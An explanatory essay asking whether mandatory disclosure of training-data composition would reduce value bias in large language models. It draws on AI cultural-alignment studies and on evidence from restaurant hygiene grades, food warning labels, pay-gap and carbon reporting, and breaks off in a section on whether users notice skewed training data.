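# Would Mandatory Disclosure of Training Data Composition Reduce AI Value Bias?

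## What is AI value bias, and how is disclosure supposed to reduce it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often give answers that favor some values over others. Someone who types "I'm struggling with a loss" might want to hear that faith will give them strength, or that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses that example to introduce a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked a favorite from four replies to each. One reply was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers work. Of the other three, one leaned towards one side of a value divide, one towards the opposite side, and one towards neither. Americans picked the default answer 61% of the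 time and Indians 35%.

The researchers also put the requests to 21 models and scored the replies on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular ones. The second runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual autonomy and tolerance). In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular and self-expressive region, which held only 41% of the human scores. The 41% is approximate, because an AI judge did the scoring and agreed with the human labels 80 to 91% of the time. The direction of the tilt is not in much doubt, since Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found the same lean towards self-expression in every model they could place, including Chinese ones, although the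 position of any single model was noisy.

The bias is easier to see in personal advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, a newly married woman writes that her husband and both families expect her to give up her job. The replies stressed her career and her right to choose. This individualism did not extend to the workplace, where the models advised an employee who wanted to challenge a manager to be cautious. The audit was small and used AI models as judges, so it is more useful as an illustration of the pattern than as a measurement of it.

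Value bias is a systematic tilt in the moral, political or cultural positions a model expresses, measured against a stated population or standard. It differs from ignorance, since a model can describe arranged marriage accurately and still steer every user away from it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) also distinguishes factual knowledge of a culture from values, which are principles for judging and guiding behavior. Some researchers avoid the word "bias" because it suggests a fault that needs correcting. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, prefer "stance", which doesn't require a standard of comparison and means the position (support, neutral or oppose) that a text or a model's answer takes on an issue.

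### Bias compared with what?

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the standard used to judge it. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, four models gave the top score, 10 out of 10, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. A country's average can reach 10 only if every respondent answers 10, so these models score above the average of every country. Many people would still call 10 the right answer and would object to a model that lowered its score to fit local opinion.

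If the goal is to match some population, though, developers have to say whose preferences define success, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. One country is the simplest choice, but *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) notes that a model that fits one population is by the same measure a bad fit for the others. A world average gives most weight to the most populous countries and may describe nobody in particular.

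National averages have a similar weakness. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns that they can hide minorities within a country. Wu and Bodhwani give a made-up example in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes and in the second 20% do, so the overall share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A model that swaps the two groups' answers also produces 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so it matches the overall share exactly but misses each group's share by 60 percentage points. The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice, since it found that preferences on everyday requests differed widely within each country but were very similar between countries.

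Measuring bias against a neutral midpoint avoids choosing a population as the baseline, but somebody still has to decide where the middle is. Ceron and colleagues had to label documents as left, right or neutral, and they concede that centrism is an ideology too. A plain description of a country's tax system reads as neutral, but adding a few words about its inefficiencies makes it a political text.

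Agreeing on which population's values a model should reflect doesn't settle how the model should behave. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between covering the range of views people hold, following whatever perspective a user specifies, and giving each answer as often as people do. A model asked whether a city should close more streets to cars could do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

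Most familiar disclosure rules do not face this problem. Customers all want safe food, so when a city makes restaurants post hygiene grades, everyone who reacts to a grade pushes the restaurant the same way. Readers of a disclosure about values can push in opposite directions. The same figures may lead some customers to ask for more religious answers and others to ask for fewer, and a developer who satisfies either group has increased the bias as the other measures it.

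### How a model is made

Disclosure proposals concern the material used to train a model, which developers introduce in stages. They start with a corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from the web. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in this corpus. After each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty. If most passages on a question take one side, the model becomes more likely to produce text on that side. This is the simplest reason to expect the corpus to affect a model's values. A model that has been through only pre-training is called a base model, and it continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

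Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimization, it becomes more likely to give answers like those rated better than others. Annotators, people developers pay to write, label or rate examples, supply some of these answers and ratings. AI models supply much of the rest by writing example answers (synthetic data) and rating answers in place of people (AI feedback).

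OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data, gives a sense of the proportions. Ceron and colleagues list these sizes:

| Stage | Size of the data |
|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 4.05 terabytes |
| Later pre-training on more carefully filtered text | 180 gigabytes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 gigabytes |
| Preference optimization | 810 megabytes |

The fine-tuning and preference data together come to less than a thousandth of the pre-training data. But their influence is out of proportion to their size, because models are trained on them last and they deal directly with how an assistant should answer.

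Preference datasets can also depend on very few people. The paper reporting the five-country survey introduces a preference dataset with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in an earlier dataset, HH. Annotators are also limited in what they can prefer, because they usually choose among replies that a model has written. In 60 to 80% of cases, the models in the survey produced four replies with no traditional one, or with no survival-oriented one. A table of annotators' nationalities would not reveal that annotators who would have preferred such a reply had no way to record it.

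Composition means the shares of training data that come from each language, region, culture, source type or viewpoint. Researchers who find a Western tilt in models usually suspect composition as the cause, and the known imbalances are large. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI datasets, examined more than 1,800 of them and found that most came from Europe and North America. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for under 0.2%, according to *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*. These figures show that the data is imbalanced, but not that the imbalance causes the tilt. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that it does, partly because models developed in China and trained heavily on Chinese text fall on the same side of the values map as American ones.

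### Datasheets and data statements

The idea of documenting a dataset's composition predates today's chatbots. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed it from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The proposed datasheet is a set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. The composition questions cover whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set, for instance in geographic coverage, and which subpopulations appear in what proportions. Other questions cover who collected the data and what they were paid.

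Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a version for language data that is closer to current proposals about culture. A data statement specifies the language variety precisely, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto rather than just English. It describes the speakers by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class, and does the same for the annotators, on the grounds that people's backgrounds affect how they perceive what they label. One worked example covers about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. Its expert annotators were 13 women and 3 men, 11 of them white Europeans, all recruited for their knowledge of intersectional feminism. Another 1,065 crowdworkers also labeled tweets, but the statement records only where they lived. Anyone training a moderation system on those labels would want to know who the experts were and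 how little was recorded about the crowdworkers.

Documentation was meant mostly to help people match data to its use. Bender and Friedman imagine an American hospital that builds a system to spot disease outbreaks from tweets and shares it with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The system fails there because one component, trained on edited American and British English, discards Nigerian English as foreign. A data statement would have let the Nigerian staff see the problem before they installed the system. This is a failure of accuracy, and everyone involved wants it fixed. Value bias is harder to address because a reader who learns where the text came from still has to work out which opinions the model learned from it and whether they are the wrong ones.

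Both teams acknowledged limits to their proposals. Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets don't prove what a dataset contains or completely solve bias. Bender and Friedman call data statements enabling infrastructure and say that nobody could test their effects until people began using them. They still wanted full statements to be required in the documentation of language systems in industry, government and universities. Both teams also recognized the difficulty of documenting web text, whose authors are often anonymous. That difficulty has grown because web text now makes up most of large models' training data.

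Datasheets remain standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations admit no training dataset to their registries without one. However, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators of public datasets describe intended uses fairly well but often leave composition, collection and processing blank, the parts that matter most here. Such gaps are one argument for mandatory disclosure, and the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

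### How a published document could change a model

A disclosure rule does not touch the model itself. For it to reduce value bias through outside pressure, five things have to happen:

1. The disclosure is specific and true. "Publicly available web data" gives no indication of which cultures are missing.
2. Someone reads and understands it. For a technical document this is more likely to be an intermediary (a journalist, researcher, regulator, ratings body or business customer who acts on it for others) than an ordinary user.
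3. That reader can reward or punish the developer, by buying elsewhere, for example, or by causing embarrassment or opening an investigation.
4. The developer responds by changing the data, and not merely the description of the data or the marketing.
5. The changed data changes the model's values, in the intended direction.

For example, a developer might report that 1% of its corpus is in Hindi. An Indian ministry notices and makes a contract conditional on improvement. The developer adds Hindi text, and the model's advice on family disputes moves closer to what Indians would say. Each of these five steps is plausible, but if any of them fails, the model's advice doesn't improve. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding given the ones before it, the whole sequence would succeed about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33).

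Research on older disclosure rules gives reason to worry about the early steps. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen policies, from financial reporting to school report cards, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) compared eight major policies and concluded that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both its users and the organizations that publish it. The last step has no close parallel in those fields. Removing an ingredient from a food changes what customers eat, but adding text in another language to the training data changes a model's values only if the data's composition drives them.

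Disclosure could also reduce bias more directly, without an outside reader. A developer that has to count the languages in its corpus may learn something and decide to act on it. Gebru and colleagues put this first among their aims for dataset creators, who should read the questions before collecting any data and can change their plans as they answer. This still works only if the count is honest, the developer is willing to change the data, and the data affects the model. Somebody in the company also has to think about the answers, which is why Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets automatically. Researchers have since built tools that partly do so, and these can help complete the section on composition.

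## When has mandatory disclosure changed what producers do?

Producers sometimes respond to a disclosure rule by changing the product, which food companies call reformulation. For AI bias, reformulation matters more than how ordinary users react, because a changed product reaches people who never read the disclosure. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling* (2026), a review of the Nutri-Score food label, likewise points out that better recipes improve what people eat whether or not they look at the label.

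The best evidence comes from restaurant hygiene grades, food labels, pay-gap reporting and carbon reporting. Researchers have compared producers before and after a disclosure rule, or producers that had to disclose with similar ones that did not. Most of the effects they found are modest, and later research has cast doubt on the most famous one.

### Why sellers don't disclose everything already

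In theory, a disclosure law should be unnecessary. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 that customers cannot see. Customers assume that each restaurant has the average score of 70, so the restaurants with 90 and 80 gain by posting theirs. The remaining three average 60, so the restaurant with 70 posts its score too. The last two average 55, so the restaurant with 60 also posts. Customers can then infer that the remaining restaurant has the lowest score. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom first analyzed it in 1981.

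Unraveling works only if sellers can prove their quality at no cost and customers treat silence as a bad sign, and these conditions often don't hold. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023), a review of 39 studies, looked at voluntary labels that rate how healthy a food is, such as stars, ticks and traffic lights. Fewer than 35% of products carried them, and those products tended to be healthier. A Canadian health logo was on fewer than 5% of products ten years after its launch. The best producers disclosed, as the theory predicts, but shoppers did not avoid unlabeled products enough to make the other producers follow.

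Manufacturers were more willing to use labels that gave numbers without any judgment than traffic-light labels. Two years after both came into use in Britain, 62% of products had the industry's own numerical label and 30% had traffic lights. So when producers choose the format, they may choose one that is hard to act on. A mandatory rule can set the format as well as require disclosure.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

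In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing their score. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

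In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 over those years, but much of the rise came from changes in how the county scored. In July 1997, for example, inspectors stopped deducting points for their overall impression of a restaurant, which added about 8 points. After adjusting for such changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that mandatory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

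Restaurant owners had a financial reason to improve. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Under mandatory display, an A restaurant's revenue was 5.7% higher than before the cards existed, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue was about 0.7% higher for a B restaurant and 1% lower for a C restaurant.

Some cities in the county let owners choose whether to display the card, at least for a time. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, not much less than under the mandatory rule. This could mean that unraveling began once a standard card existed. But Jin and Leslie caution that owners in those cities may have expected display to become mandatory and prepared for it.

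Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore used hospital records, and reported that the cards cut hospitalizations for foodborne illness by 20%. That figure became very influential. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review, found little evidence for disclosure policies in general but presented the Los Angeles study as the model of success. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since the Los Angeles study was published.

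Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined the hospital result after planning their own trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. The calculation is

(change in Los Angeles) − (change in the comparison area),

so that anything affecting both places equally drops out. They also subtracted the corresponding difference for digestive illnesses unrelated to food. The method goes wrong if some other event affects only one of the places, and Ho and colleagues found such an event when they extended the records from five years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades arrived. Hospitalizations in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling.

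When Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California, most of this problem goes away, but the estimated effect disappears too. After grading began in Los Angeles, the average logarithm of hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 0.19, or roughly 17%, both there and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues ran the original model on those other counties as if they had introduced grades, it estimated an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

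In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained their conclusion for the state as a whole. They agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and was not significant in comparison with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have led restaurants in nearby counties to improve too. This is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and the outbreak is the simpler explanation.

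Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the findings on scores and revenue. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start of the program to 83% in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. However, the hospital data had been the main reason to believe that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without that data, the Los Angeles program is good evidence that public grades can make producers pursue better grades, but much weaker evidence that the grades protected anyone's health.

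### Warning labels and recipes

Food labels are a more reliable test, because researchers can look up what is in the food. Chile's Food Act, which took effect in June 2016, was the first national law to require warning labels on packaged food. A product must carry a warning, such as "High in sugar", for each limit it exceeds on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019.

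Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals. They used nutrition tables from before and after the law and the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers. In 2016, 27 of the cereals covered by the law were over the sugar limit. By 2018, nine of these had moved below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams per 100 grams, just under the limit. Thirteen of the 55 cereals over the calorie limit also moved below it, eight of them to around 350. Average sugar content, weighted by sales before the law, fell by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%.

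The study had no comparison group of Chilean cereals not covered by the law, so a general trend towards less sugar might explain some of the fall. The strongest evidence that manufacturers were responding to the labels is that recipes clustered just under a legal limit, which a general trend would not cause.

Producers had good reason to respond, because sales of labeled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabeled ones. Sales of cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories fell by about 40%, and the drop lasted. Cereals with a reputation for being high in calories lost sales for only about six months. The label reduced sales mainly when shoppers learned something new from it.

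Barahona and colleagues also built a model of the cereal market to separate manufacturers' response from shoppers'. With recipes and prices held constant, the labels gave consumers a benefit worth 1.1% of their spending on cereal. When manufacturers could change recipes and prices in the model, the benefit rose to 1.8%. Price changes alone slightly reduced the benefit, so the improvement came from the recipes. The best limit also depends on who is expected to respond. If only shoppers are, the limit should separate the products as clearly as possible, but a lower limit gives manufacturers more reason to cut sugar.

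The effect varied greatly between foods. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the analysis to the rest of the supermarket and found that sugar bought per dollar fell by 9% and calories by 6%. Manufacturers reformulated nearly all the yogurts that had been over the sugar limit, but fewer than 10% of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener and keep the taste, but sugar also gives cookies bulk, and they may crumble without it. Products that started far above the limit were also less likely to change, presumably because a small reduction would not have removed the warning. By 2021, after the limits had tightened, many drinks and yogurts had been reformulated again and clustered just under the new limits.

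Other Latin American countries have reported changes in the same direction. *A scoping review of assessment of front-of-pack labeling policy implementation and response* (2025) cites a study in Peru in which sugar fell by 36.7% and sodium by 14% after warning labels were introduced. It also reports that the share of products over the sodium limit in Mexico fell by up to 63 percentage points in some food groups. Salgado, Pedraza and colleagues explain in *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* (2025) that Mexico's rule also covers products with non-caloric sweeteners, so a manufacturer cannot avoid every warning by replacing sugar with one of these sweeteners.

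The results are less consistent when researchers pool different kinds of labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries. Consumers took in 6.6% fewer calories, and manufacturers cut artificial trans fat by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9%. The trans fat and sodium figures rest on only three and four studies respectively, and the plausible range for sodium runs from under 1% to 17%. Tufts University's announcement, *Front and center* (2018), adds that labels had no significant effect on the sugar, calories or saturated fat in manufacturers' products, although few studies had looked. The senior author, Dariush Mozaffarian, thought trans fat and sodium might be easier to change than natural ingredients because both are additives. Trans fat also faced outright restrictions, which Denmark introduced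 in 2004, so labels may not explain all of its decline.

### Pay gaps

Employers have also changed what they pay in response to disclosure rules. A 2006 change in Danish law requires firms above a certain size to produce separate wage statistics for men and women. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022) compared firms covered by the law with firms not covered, before and after the change. The pay gap in the covered firms fell by 2 percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level. Most of this came from slower growth in men's wages, which many supporters of the rules probably did not intend.

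The United Kingdom went further by making the figures public. Since 2018, employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their mean and median pay gaps on their own websites and on a government portal. *Pay transparency and gender equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2025) used the size cutoff to estimate the effect and found that the rule closed 19% of the gap. Men's pay again grew more slowly, and according to a summary by the American Economic Association, the policy did not work by raising women's salaries.

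*The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports a less favorable result. Between the first and second years of reporting, the gap narrowed only in firms with 250 to 499 employees. Comparing published figures from those two years cannot show what would have happened without the rule, and it misses anything employers did before they first reported. The estimate from Blundell and colleagues is more convincing for that reason. Still, the 2021 result suggests that many employers may have changed little even if the average effect was 19%.

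The blog post also explains that the published gap does not measure unequal pay for the same job. A large gap can mean that men hold more of the senior posts, that women have chosen lower-paid roles or left work earlier in their careers, or that the employer is breaking the law. An employer can therefore reduce the gap without addressing the cause the public had in mind. For example, it can give men smaller raises, which costs less than narrowing the gap by promoting women.

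Composition figures for training data have the same weakness. A developer whose corpus is 1% Hindi can raise that share to almost 2% by discarding half of everything else, without adding any Hindi text. If a rule is meant to increase the amount of Hindi text, it should require developers to disclose the amount as well as the share.

### Carbon emissions

Studies of greenhouse gas disclosure have found effects of a similar size. Since 2013 the UK has required listed companies to state their emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to comparable European firms, with no significant loss in gross margins. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) estimated a 7.9% reduction at American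 industrial sites after the government began publishing each site's emissions.

Shoppers had almost nothing to do with the American result. Tomar's evidence suggests that managers used the figures to compare their sites with competitors', and that worry about future legislation gave them a reason to catch up. Section 1 described how a developer might learn something by counting the languages in its own corpus, and Tomar's study suggests that the count is more useful when other developers have to publish theirs.

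An older American program, the Toxics Release Inventory, is better known but harder to assess. Congress created it in 1986, and it requires industrial plants to report how much of certain chemicals they release. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but plants mostly estimated their own releases. Every plant above the size limits in the covered industries had to report, so there is no obvious comparison group. Other regulations also tightened over the same years.

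### Why producers may react when few customers do

Fung, Graham and Weil, who studied eighteen policies, describe successful disclosure as an "action cycle". People use the information to make different choices, producers notice and change what they do, and the next disclosure reflects the change. Los Angeles and Chile both fit this description, since restaurants with an A grade earned more and cereals with a warning sold less.

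Producers can also react before customers do anything. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman describe a "telltale heart effect", after the Edgar Allan Poe story whose guilty narrator is convinced that everyone can hear a noise only he has noticed. Managers know what is in the disclosure and find it embarrassing, so they may overestimate how closely the public will read it. If this is common, disclosure could improve products even when almost no customers read it.

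The evidence for this effect is suggestive. Blundell and colleagues found signs that publishing pay gaps increased public scrutiny, and that the employers most exposed to it narrowed their gaps the most. That fits a fear of embarrassment, but these employers were also getting actual attention. If fear alone were enough, we might expect producers to act before a rule takes effect. The results on food labels are mixed. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* cites one study in which Belgian cereal makers cut sodium by 20% ahead of a new label, and another in which Chilean manufacturers changed little or nothing before theirs. Most of the reformulation in Mexico also came after the rule.

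Most of the attention to AI developers' disclosures would come from intermediaries and rivals. The example of UK employers suggests that such attention can be enough to change what producers do when the disclosure includes a number that outsiders can easily judge as good or bad.

### What the successful rules have in common

Differences within and between these cases give some idea of which conditions help disclosure succeed. But nobody has tested those conditions by varying them one at a time, and the cases are famous partly because they seemed to succeed.

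The disclosures that changed what producers do gave simple information in a standard form. A letter grade, a warning or a single percentage lets an outsider compare producers in seconds. The review of 39 food-label studies found that nearly all the studies of labels with a built-in judgment reported some reformulation, while the two studies of labels with bare numbers found none. One British study compared the two formats directly and found that sodium fell consistently only in products with traffic-light labels. This evidence is thin, and the carbon rules had some effect with plain numbers. But tonnes of carbon are a single quantity that everyone wants to be lower, whereas a list of the languages and regions in a training corpus is not a single quantity and has no agreed direction of improvement.

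People agreed on what these rules should achieve, but as section 1 noted, they don't agree on what a disclosure about values should achieve. Even the pay-gap rules, which are more controversial than hygiene grades, give employers a clear target of zero. The nearest equivalent for training data would be a narrower aim that most people accept, such as including enough text in each widely spoken language for a model to represent its speakers' views accurately.

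Producers also need to be able to make the change at a reasonable cost. The best evidence for this is the contrast between yogurt and cookies, which faced the same law in the same shops. AI developers can filter a corpus or change its mix fairly easily. Finding a large amount of new text in a language with little published writing is harder, more like taking the sugar out of a cookie. Producers may also make the easiest change even when it is the wrong one. Report cards for heart surgery, for instance, led hospitals to be more selective about which patients they treated.

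Somebody has to be able to check the disclosed figures, and that can be expensive. Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003. New York City set aside $3.2 million when it introduced restaurant grades, which increased its food safety program's budget by roughly 19%. Pay gaps are cheaper to check because employers already keep payroll records, and Bennedsen and colleagues could measure the Danish effect with detailed administrative data. Training corpora have no equivalent records already kept for another purpose, so a regulator would need access to the data or to the developer's processing logs.

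Finally, the published measure has to be closely tied to the result people care about. Sugar content meets this condition easily. A hygiene score is less direct, since it describes the state of a kitchen, while customers want to avoid illness. In Los Angeles, hygiene scores rose, but a fall in illness could not be confirmed. Training data composition is even less direct, because the link between a corpus and a model's values is uncertain (see section 1).

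## Do people choose differently when information is disclosed?

Restaurant grades and food warnings pressured producers partly because customers could read them at a glance. A description of training data takes much longer to read. If ordinary chatbot users ignore it, the pressure on developers has to come from intermediaries, who are fewer but may have more influence.

### How many people read disclosures

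*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested the "informed-minority hypothesis", that a few careful buyers in a competitive market are enough to keep sellers from using bad contract terms. The study tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. Comparing products online takes little effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that shoppers were deterred by the effort of reading and understanding the terms rather than of getting to them.

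Sellers had little to fear from the few shoppers who read the license agreement. If all of them had left over a bad term, the seller would have lost 0.1 to 0.2% of its shoppers. Restaurants in Los Angeles had much more revenue at stake in their grades. License agreements may be an extreme case, but a technical summary of a training corpus is more like a license agreement than a restaurant's letter grade.

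In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) say they think mandated disclosure usually fails, partly because a single disclosure can contain more than a person can absorb (overload) and partly because each disclosure competes for attention with all the others (accumulation). They imagine someone who tries to read every disclosure that comes up in a day. As Bubb recounts in *TMI?*, this person pauses the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial, then spends breakfast studying the toaster's warning label and the nutrition facts. Shortening a document reduces overload but does much less to reduce accumulation. A chatbot's training summary would add to the terms of use and privacy notices that people already receive from the chatbot and every other service they use.

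Better design may not solve the problem either. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people misread information in so many ways that a format designed to prevent one error can cause another.

Critics thought the two had gone too far. One objected in The Regulatory Review that they had ignored many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Another, in the same publication, agreed that disclosure usually fails but blamed weak regulation, with disclosure as a "fig leaf" for it. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb equally rejects a general presumption against disclosure and a general faith in it, and calls for researchers to test which disclosures work. The measured effects vary widely from one disclosure to another, which supports Bubb's position.

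### Calorie labels and payday loans

Calorie labels avoid most of the problems of license agreements because they consist of one number, which people see while they are choosing. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on these labels for Cochrane, an organization that assesses health research. Across 25 studies, labels led people to select 1.8% fewer calories. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* equates this to 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, or about two almonds, and adds that small daily changes can matter if people keep them up.

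The evidence is better than it was in 2018, when an earlier Cochrane review found only a few studies of low certainty, but it still has gaps. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* covers studies only up to August 2021, and the reviewers are not confident in their estimates for alcohol. Even so, an effect of 1.8% from such a simple label is discouraging for any disclosure that takes more work to use. Chile's warnings, which included a judgment about the product, affected cereal sales much more.

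Payday loans are a more encouraging case. These small, expensive loans fall due on the borrower's next payday, and a borrower who can't repay can pay another fee to extend the loan. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, ran a field experiment at a national chain of payday lenders. They suspected that borrowers thought about one fee at a time and overlooked how the fees added up, so they put short messages on the envelopes that held the borrowers' cash (Credit Slips, *Disclosure 2.5*, 2013).

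One message showed payday borrowers how their fees grew in dollars over several pay cycles, compared with other kinds of credit. A second compared annual interest rates, and a third showed how long borrowers typically take to repay. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in field experiments, reports in its summary, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, that borrowing per pay cycle fell by $55 (23%) with the dollar message, $38 (16%) with the interest rates and $28 (12%) with the repayment times. Bertrand and Morse also found that the dollar message led people to take out 11% fewer new loans over the next four months.

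These effects are large for a few lines on an envelope. However, lenders did not change their behavior during the experiment, and Credit Slips considers this a serious limit on applying the results to a general rule. If every lender had to print the message, some might change their fees or advertising in response.

The dollar message was designed to spare borrowers the arithmetic, which may be why it worked best. A statement like "This corpus is 1% Hindi" leaves readers to work out how the model's advice will differ as a result. A regulator could not easily require developers to state that difference, because the link between a corpus and a model's values is uncertain. Comparing the model's answers with what people in India say would come closer to the dollar message.

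### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure can also leave people worse off. The standard example is an adviser with a conflict of interest, such as a doctor paid by a drug company. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people who learn of a conflict don't discount the advice enough. Advisers may also give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. Some feel that disclosing it gives them moral license to exaggerate, and some exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

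Disclosing a conflict of interest backfires whenever it increases the adviser's exaggeration by more than it increases the buyer's discount. In a hypothetical example, suppose an adviser overstates the value of a house by $20,000 and a slightly suspicious buyer takes off $5,000, so the buyer overpays by $15,000. The adviser then has to disclose a commission and starts overstating the value by $30,000. The buyer now takes off $10,000 but overpays by $20,000.

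*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both of the advisers' motives. Disclosure has produced better results in other experiments. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge the disagreement and note that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to limit the harm outside the laboratory. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest still includes disclosure.

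A model's value bias is rarely a deliberate lie, so it resembles the cases in which Cain and Banker expect disclosure to do little. A user who learns that a chatbot's training data is mostly American has no obvious way to tell how much to discount its marriage advice. The effect of disclosure on advisers applies less directly. Publishing a disclosure won't make the model exaggerate, but its developer might feel that publishing it was enough.

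### Whether users notice skewed training data

Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar, who study how people respond to media technology, have tested how users interpret training data when they see it. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), they and Eunchae Jang built 12 versions of a prototype AI system that was supposed to recognize emotions in faces. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the three experiments, with 769 participants in total. In one, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In another, some participants saw training data with no Black faces.

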